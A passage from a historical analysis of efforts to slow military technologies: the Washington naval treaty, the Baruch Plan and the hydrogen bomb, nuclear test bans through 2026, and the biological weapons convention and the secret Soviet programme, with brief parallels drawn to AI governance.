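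American naval spending stayed near $350 million a year through the 1920s. Buckley agrees with another historian, William Braisted, that the savings on battleships went largely into the two carriers and naval aviation. Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, later used the episode to warn American and Soviet negotiators against limiting only their longest-range nuclear weapons.

It is less clear how far the treaty caused this shift. Britain, Japan and the United States all had carriers in service or under construction before the conference met, so their interest in carriers was not a response to the limits. The treaty also capped carrier tonnage, but the cap was generous. It allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons each, up from the 80,000 Hughes had first proposed. His proposal set no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt them from commercial types. It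 therefore left out the dual-use technology that made carriers dangerous. The treaty probably gave navies large carriers several years earlier than they would otherwise have paid for them. It is much harder to argue that without the treaty they would have kept neglecting air power until 1941.

### Checking, cheating and leaving

The treaty provided no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others the names of the ships it was replacing, the date it laid each new keel, and each new ship's tonnage and main dimensions. Hughes had also proposed banning the manufacture of hull sections, engines or guns for a capital ship before its government had authorised the ship, but the powers left this out of the final text.

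Reporting worked fairly well for battleships because a false report was easy to expose. A battleship spent years in a large shipyard, and an attaché could count how many a country had. Weight was harder to check. The treaty limit applied to a ship's weight when fully equipped and ready for sea but without fuel, and an observer on the quay could not tell how thick the armour was or what the machinery weighed. Much of the cheating was therefore about weight. Italy's cruisers of the mid-1920s exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and by the end of the decade its designers had stopped trying to keep within it.

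The larger violations came in the 1930s, as the political settlement behind the treaties broke down. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany, which was not a party to the Washington treaty, build beyond the limits set by the 1919 peace settlement. France exceeded its 70,000-ton allowance for new battleships that year by starting the *Richelieu*. When Britain objected, the French government pointed to the British deal with Germany. The United States had closed Yardley's office in 1929 and for several years had little ability to read foreign diplomatic messages.

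Japan left the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended the agreement for all of them, on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker successor in March 1936, but without Japan it restrained little. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Japan began the *Yamato* that November and kept the ship's size secret.

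The notice period largely solved the problem of breakout. A battleship took around four years to build, so a country that announced its departure or secretly laid a keel could not finish the ship before its rivals had begun their own. This long build time was part of the reason the Washington powers could do without inspectors.

### How much delay

Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a capital ship between the signing of the treaty and 1937, a gap of about fifteen years. The treaty's limits on size also held back ship design. Japan had planned ships with 18-inch guns for the 1920s, but the first battleship to carry them, the *Yamato*, entered service in December 1941, after a delay of similar length.

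The treaty does not deserve all the credit for the halt. Bruce Berkowitz, who has written on arms control, argues that it may have been irrelevant because voters would not have paid for a race anyway. Maurer answers that this makes the outcome look more certain than it was. Two earlier attempts at agreement had failed, and the British government had decided to build despite badly wanting to save money. Hughes's own figures partly support Maurer. Yards had done between 60% and more than 80% of the work on several of the American ships, and Congress would have found it awkward to abandon those for nothing. The treaty's effect is more doubtful after 1929, when the Great Depression would have cut orders anyway. The agreement itself probably delayed the largest battleships by five to ten years, with lack of money accounting for much of the remaining delay.

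Some historians think even this delay did harm. Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that the treaties caused Britain and the United States to rearm too slowly in the 1930s. The halt did reduce readiness, since shipyards closed and skilled workers left. But Congress didn't fund even the navy that the treaties allowed, which suggests that American weakness was due more to Congress than to the limits.

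The navies' move into carriers is the stronger objection. It did little to undermine the treaty's success in stopping, for over a decade, an expensive race that was turning former allies against each other. But the treaty did far less towards any aim of keeping navies from becoming more destructive, because the five powers limited the weapon they understood best and did not restrict aircraft.

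## The hydrogen bomb and the halt in nuclear testing

Countries could build nuclear weapons in secret far more easily than battleships, and a single bomb could destroy a city. Between 1946 and 1963 the American and Soviet governments had several chances to slow this technology. They failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and then each developed the hydrogen bomb. Later they stopped testing for almost three years, and eventually they agreed to a treaty that moved their tests underground.

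### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented an American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He built on a report that Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal had submitted that March. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium ore. The Authority would license countries to run research reactors and produce some power. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise cheating.

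Baruch expected this arrangement to simplify inspections. If no government may run a uranium enrichment plant, an inspector who finds one has found a violation, whatever the plant is for (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Baruch worried more about how quickly a country could get a bomb. He thought another country would need several years to make one from nothing. But once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, a much harsher rule than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

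The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. President Harry Truman refused any deal that eliminated American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft, summarised in the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), governments would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that in July he told a committee the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated". He left international sanctions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Dutch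 delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, was unconvinced. In *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) he recalls that thirty countries signed a protocol against gas and bacteria in 1925, yet all the major states continued their research and held large stocks during the war.

Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. Baruch offered to proceed in stages but set no date for the last one. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with nobody checking whether Soviet scientists had stopped work.

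At the end of December the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better schedule. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Some later scholars also stress the plan's unequal terms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites one reading that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Proponents of that reading extend the warning to plans for AI.

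Both governments plainly wanted the bomb, since the United States had it and the Soviet Union was running a crash programme to get it. The proposed limit covered everything from ore to research, and inspectors could probably have enforced it if the Soviet Union had let them in. It did not, and the plan caused no delay. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American one. Most American atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years.

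### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

Few people in Washington remembered that prediction, and the Soviet test came as a shock. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, with allies in Congress and the Pentagon, wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the "Super". The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for their opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

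The first atomic bombs released energy through fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected that starting the reaction would require tritium, another form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Once ignition worked, engineers could make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. Only the size of the aircraft carrying it limited the bomb's power, and a ship could carry a larger bomb.

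The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It was not more confident because only a full test would show whether a design worked, and several tests might fail first. A country that could not test would therefore have had great trouble developing one.

All eight members opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that recommended giving up the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that "a super bomb should never be produced". They considered that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it and that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

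In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light," but they linked American restraint to a pledge by other nations. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors because instruments would very probably detect another country's test.

The committee's proposed limit covered only the hydrogen bomb. It recommended more fission bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, and strongly favoured research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. People later disputed how firmly the majority opposed the hydrogen bomb. At the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, Oppenheimer said the opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". Pressed on the wording, he conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself and not merely a crash effort, according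 to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

### Truman's decision and the race that followed

Most of the Atomic Energy commissioners sided with their advisers. In November they told Truman the decision was too large for them to settle. In their report, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they estimated that a Super would obliterate 100 square miles or more.

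Advocates of the hydrogen bomb argued that Soviet scientists would sooner or later build one, so an American refusal would at best make the country a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between this bomb and any other weapon. In January 1950, Truman agreed to go ahead. The Soviet Union began its own high-priority programme at about the same time, although neither side knew how far the other had got.

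In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of any size. The main tests followed quickly. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb, with liquid fuel |
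| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb, built as a backup |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Mixed fission and fusion, not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that an aircraft could carry with some adaptation |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Similar in principle to Bravo |

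### York's case for waiting

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reexamined the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example.

In York's account, Joe 4 would still have exploded in August 1953. It would not have put the Soviet Union ahead, because the United States would already have had the equally powerful King bomb. But American instruments would have shown at once that the Soviet bomb used fusion, and Washington would have started a crash programme. The actual programme took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, the United States would have had a superbomb in April 1956. York thought better computers and several more years of research on boosting could have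 brought that forward to September 1955.

He then considered two possible Soviet dates.

| Scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

The later Soviet date assumes that Soviet designers learned from the Mike test. It showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have held clues to how that design worked. York thought that without Mike they would have taken some years longer to find the idea on their own. Even in his worst case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. Going from a prototype to a useful number of bombs usually takes years, and the United States could produce them faster.

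York also saw a possible benefit in a delay, which might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were both in power. They took more interest in arms control than Truman and Stalin. York thought the chance that they would have stopped the superbomb was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

York's estimate of Soviet progress is open to challenge. Soviet weapons designers later denied having learned anything useful from Mike's fallout. If they needed no help from it, the worst case becomes more likely, though the news that Mike had worked must have encouraged them. The committee also underestimated the Soviet Union, which it thought might not have the weapon within a decade but which had it in six years.

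Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* says Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after the advance of 1951, largely because he now considered a Soviet hydrogen bomb inevitable. York also had the advantage of knowing how the race turned out. Truman had to decide five months after a surprise Soviet advance, and he could not know that the next one would be as manageable as Joe 4.

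York's calculation also leaves out much of the politics. In 1957 the first Soviet satellite alarmed Americans far more than its military value justified, and a Soviet superbomb might have done the same if it had come before an American one.

His military argument is still persuasive. The United States could have retaliated with its existing bombs even if the Soviet Union had built the superbomb first, so it could safely have waited. The claim that waiting would also have held the Soviet Union back is more speculative. On York's figures, American restraint would have delayed the first superbomb by about three years, but Truman rejected the advice, so it caused no delay.

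### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Bravo test made nuclear testing a public issue. Its fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years, scientists, churches and non-aligned governments campaigned for a halt.

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would suspend nuclear tests, just after finishing a large series of them. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty. Soviet scientists exploded two more devices in early November, and then all three countries stopped.

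The moratorium was only a set of public statements. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first and did not resume. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The American halt was also incomplete, since Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, less than the energy from a pound of TNT.

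At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. It tested on 1 September and exploded more than fifty devices by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Preparations for such a series must have begun before the announcement. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

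The Soviet return to testing was the kind of breakout that the battleship treaties had avoided by requiring two years' notice. The head start brought the Soviets no obvious lasting advantage, but it did political damage. President John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. All three governments clearly wanted to test, so the halt did hold them back, but it covered only explosions. Their laboratories went on designing weapons, and the governments made up much of the lost testing in the rush of 1961 and 1962.

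### What monitors could detect

Nuclear explosions above ground are hard to hide. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by catching its debris on filters. Underground tests were harder to detect.

| Place of test | Main evidence at a distance | Under the 1963 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Radioactive debris and low-frequency pressure waves | Forbidden |
| Under water | Sound that carries across oceans, and debris | Forbidden |
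| Outer space | Radiation that satellites can record | Forbidden |
| Underground | Tremors, which can resemble a small earthquake | Allowed if no debris crossed the border |

American tests late in 1958 suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. In 1959 American researchers calculated that a country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while Khrushchev, who suspected spying, offered two or three.

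The negotiators ended the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It needed no inspectors because each country could detect the others' banned tests from outside their borders. Fermi and Rabi had proposed much the same method of checking in 1949. A party could withdraw on three months' notice.

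### What the 1963 treaty slowed

The treaty ended American, Soviet and British testing in the open air, and fallout declined. It also made testing the largest bombs impractical, since nobody could contain a 50-megaton explosion underground. High-altitude tests stopped too, which left some questions about missile defence unanswered.

The treaty did much less to slow the design of warheads. Lendon (2026), in *Good News*, gives the Arms Control Association's count of 1,030 American tests and 715 Soviet or Russian ones. About four-fifths of the American tests were underground, nearly all of them after the treaty. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme in return for their support, and the laboratories used it to develop smaller and lighter warheads, including those for missiles that carry several. Underground tests replaced the banned ones on a large scale, as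 both sides had expected when they signed.

The treaty also did not bind countries that stayed out of it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980.

Later agreements extended the limits to underground tests. A 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Return of Nuclear Testing?* describes how the treaty stalled for years in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Monitors could easily detect a large explosion but struggled to tell whether it was 140 kilotons or 160. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty came into force two years later.

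### A ban that never took effect

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Congress then imposed a moratorium, which later administrations continued. France and China stopped in 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. By its thirtieth anniversary 179 states had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it has never entered into force. It cannot do so until every country on a list of 44 ratifies it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

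Governments have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has, most recently in September 2017. In January 2026, the period since that test became the longest without a known nuclear explosion since 1945.

The halt has probably slowed newcomers more than the established powers. American laboratories replaced explosions with computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can check the results against data from more than a thousand tests, whereas China has conducted 45. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts warned that renewed American testing would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. The United States gave up explosions when it needed them less than its rivals did, so its restraint is weaker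 evidence that governments can slow military technology than a similar halt in the 1950s would have been.

### Testing policy in late 2026

In late October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to refer to missiles. A week later President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to prepare for tests of their own.

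Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave a clearer account in February 2026. He said the United States would not go back to huge explosions like Mike but would match what he claimed China and Russia were doing in secret (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). He cited a tremor near China's test site on 22 June 2020, which he attributed to a nuclear explosion muffled by a large cavity. American officials put the explosion's force at ten tonnes of TNT (HotNews.ro, *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*, 2026). China called the accusation "outright lies", and Russia also denies testing.

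Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said that its monitors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that they can observe only explosions of 500 tonnes or more. The alleged test was one-fiftieth of that size. A study of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. Even a 500-tonne explosion is only a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, so the dispute does not show that large tests can escape notice. In the autumn of 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

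Neither Washington nor Moscow had announced a nuclear explosion by mid-November 2026. On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, urged the nuclear powers to keep to their voluntary moratoria but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. He also warned that Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). Four days later Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

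## The renunciation of biological weapons

In 1946 the United States refused to give up its atomic bombs until a system of international control was working. In November 1969 it gave up its biological weapons without such a system or any promise from the Soviet Union. Biological weapons use germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) against people, livestock or crops. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

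### What the United States had

The American programme began during the Second World War. Its scientists worked at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas produced the germs that cause anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases. In the mid-1960s the military tested living germs near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, where aircraft sprayed them upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. The results persuaded weapons scientists that one aircraft could infect people over a very large area.

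The Army also released bacteria it thought harmless over American cities to see how a cloud would travel. A ship sprayed them towards San Francisco in 1950, and in 1966 testers dropped them into the New York subway. In 1977 the Army acknowledged that it had run 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, some over populated areas.

The programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when President Richard Nixon ended it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

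### Why Nixon ended it

Protests over chemical weapons drew the White House's attention to the subject. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's proving ground in Utah after a nerve agent test. The following year Americans learned of plans to carry old chemical weapons across the country by rail and dump them at sea, and nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many governments considered a breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed it but had not ratified it.

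Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological programme. Nixon's science advisers opposed it, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied his former colleague Kissinger.

The opponents argued that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Diseases take days to develop, so a biological attack would not stop an advancing army, and wind and sunlight make its effects hard to predict. Biological weapons were also a slower and less certain retaliatory threat than the nuclear weapons the United States already had. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the country, the United States would reply with nuclear weapons.

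They also worried about who else might want such weapons. A nuclear programme needed rare materials and huge plants, which kept most countries out, but a biological one could be much cheaper. If the United States proved that germ weapons worked, it would show weaker states how to threaten it. It had more to gain if everyone regarded such weapons as useless and shameful.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons and said the United States would limit its biological work to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

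The decision was narrower on chemical weapons. Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, his formal order, directs officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. The chemical programme would continue in order to deter attacks and prepare for retaliation. The announcement was meant to help the Geneva Protocol through the Senate, according to the Office of the Historian, but the administration maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Nixon responded to a protest largely about chemical weapons by giving up biological weapons, which his forces were not using, while keeping the chemicals they used.

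### What the 1972 convention covers

Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Nixon supported its aims in his 1969 statement but said he would seek "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union wanted to keep chemical and biological weapons in one negotiation and opposed the British plan until 1971. The two superpowers then settled the final wording, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

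| Activity | Under the convention |
|---|---|
| Developing, producing or keeping germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification | Forbidden |
| Developing or keeping weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes | Forbidden |
| Helping anyone else to acquire them | Forbidden |
| Making vaccines and medicines, and keeping the germs needed to test them | Allowed |
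| Research | Not mentioned in the main prohibition |
| Use in war | Left mainly to the 1925 Geneva Protocol |

The main prohibition depends on purpose because the same germs and equipment can have both peaceful and military uses. A laboratory needs live anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb. The drafters could not ban the equipment without shutting down much of medicine. But a ban based on purpose would require an inspector to judge what a laboratory meant to do with its germs. Baruch had tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by proposing to forbid governments to own any dangerous nuclear plant.

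The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can consult that country or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto an investigation. Britain's first draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped this. The United States accepted the weak terms fairly easily, since it had already given up the weapons.

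### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet government did the opposite at about the same time. In the early 1970s it decided to build a much larger weapons programme around genetic engineering, then a new technique for moving genes between organisms. Its older programme had depended on germs found in nature, which scientists improved by selecting the hardiest strains. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), the aim of the new programme was to create bacteria and viruses more useful to the military than natural strains.

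Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in 1973 and 1974 that passed for a civilian drug organisation. It also made real medicines and vaccines, which helped to hide the weapons work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants working under Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, in addition to five military facilities.

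Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 25,000 to 40,000. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. The totals are uncertain partly because many employees did civilian work and others did not know what their research was for.

Soviet planners intended to use germ weapons to spread plagues among the survivors after nuclear bombs had destroyed American cities, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The scientists' products included anthrax that resisted several antibiotics. The Soviet Union therefore wanted biological weapons in addition to its nuclear arsenal, although American officials had judged that a nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary.

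### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. People downwind began to fall ill within days. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American intelligence suspected a laboratory accident, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980 but could not prove its case.

Soviet doctors later acknowledged 64 deaths. In 1992 Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city. The team interviewed families, read gravestones and used notes and tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden. They identified at least 66 deaths. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the laboratory, and animals had died much farther out along the same line. The strip followed the direction of the wind on 2 April.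 Alibek later put the toll at 105, and some émigrés had earlier reported as many as a thousand deaths. The team's count is the best documented, but it is a minimum because so many records had disappeared.

For a decade, the accident was the best evidence outsiders had of a Soviet violation, but it revealed little about the programme's size. A country could lawfully keep anthrax to test vaccines, so even proof of a leak would not have settled what the laboratory was doing.

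### Why Moscow thought the Americans were cheating too

Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. They were judging the United States partly by what their own government was doing. The convention gave neither side a way to check on the other.

In the late 1960s the US Army and the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false information suggesting that the United States had a secret biological programme besides its known one. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States", in a passage summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet leaders already held. The deception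 probably was not the main cause of the Soviet expansion, which the promise of the new genetics also encouraged.

Other facts could look suspicious from Moscow. Fort Detrick stayed open for defensive research, and Nixon's order allowed scientists to study offensive methods when defensive work required it. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that a CIA official had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin in violation of Nixon's order to destroy it. This breach was tiny compared with Biopreparat.

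Soviet propaganda did not help either. For decades from 1949, Moscow accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that all the accusations were fabricated. The leaders who ordered them knew this, but most Soviet scientists and officers did not.

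### The defectors and the admission of 1992

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. Britain and the United States protested privately. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal documents that show top Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up. In January 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid equipment and refused to answer some questions.

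In December a Soviet team including Alibek visited the former American weapons sites. He saw disused buildings and laboratories converted to other work, and concluded that the American programme had ended. He defected to the United States in 1992. An earlier visit might not have changed Soviet policy, but it would have removed one of the main justifications officials gave their scientists.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. He said in May that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia declared to the United Nations that it had run an offensive programme until that March. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another's inspectors. The visits stopped within a few years amid disputes over access, before Western inspectors had entered the main Russian military laboratories.

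According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but Washington and London never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. Since 2021 the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Talks on verification in 2026

Governments began negotiating a legally binding inspection agreement in the 1990s. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories.

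A working group set up in 2022 put verification back on the agenda. It has until December 2026 to agree on a report to the convention's next review conference, due in 2027. By the end of its August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, as CBW Events reports in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, no part of the text is final until they accept the whole report, which any country can block.

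The report would not create inspections. Its verification section mostly lists topics for a further working group to discuss, and in August delegates were still arguing over whether the results could be legally binding. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally binding", and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process might implode without an agreement.

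In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors* describes how AI might search genetic databases, scientific papers and orders for synthetic DNA for signs of a weapons programme. These searches might help inspectors decide where to look. But a secret military laboratory can avoid publishing and make its own DNA, so a search that found nothing would not establish that a country was complying.

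### Restraint by one state and restraint by treaty

The American decision is evidence that a great power can give up a weapon on its own. The United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons and its generals wanted to keep them, but it stopped before the treaty existed. There is no good evidence that it ever restarted an offensive programme. The halt has lasted 57 years, longer than any other in the cases so far.

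Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is weaker evidence about whether governments can slow a technology that their leaders think they need. The Army wanted biological weapons, but the White House had decided that nuclear weapons made them redundant. Nixon did not give up chemical weapons on the same terms, because his government still saw a use for them. The renunciation also did not restrict civilian biology. Researchers went on developing genetic engineering for medicine and industry, and the Soviet weapons programme drew on their published results.

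The Soviet case supports the opposite reading, that a ban without verification slows only the states that obey it. Moscow ran its programme under the convention for about seventeen years. The first defector to describe it from the inside came fourteen years after the convention took effect, far too late to provide the "timely warning" that Jervis considered necessary. The convention did not visibly delay Soviet work, and may even have made the programme more attractive by removing the chief competitor.

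Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban did surprisingly little harm to the United States. Soviet germs could have killed a great many people, but the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so it could tolerate being wrong about Soviet compliance. A government that expected frontier AI to decide the balance of power could not take that risk with a rival.

The treaty's effect on everyone else is harder to measure. It now binds 189 countries (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified it, built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa ran a smaller secret programme while fully bound by it. Still, the weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Some governments may have had no use for a weapon that is slow and hard to aim. But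 the treaty made it shameful to want one, and even the Soviet Union never claimed a right to its programme.

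## AI in the war in Ukraine

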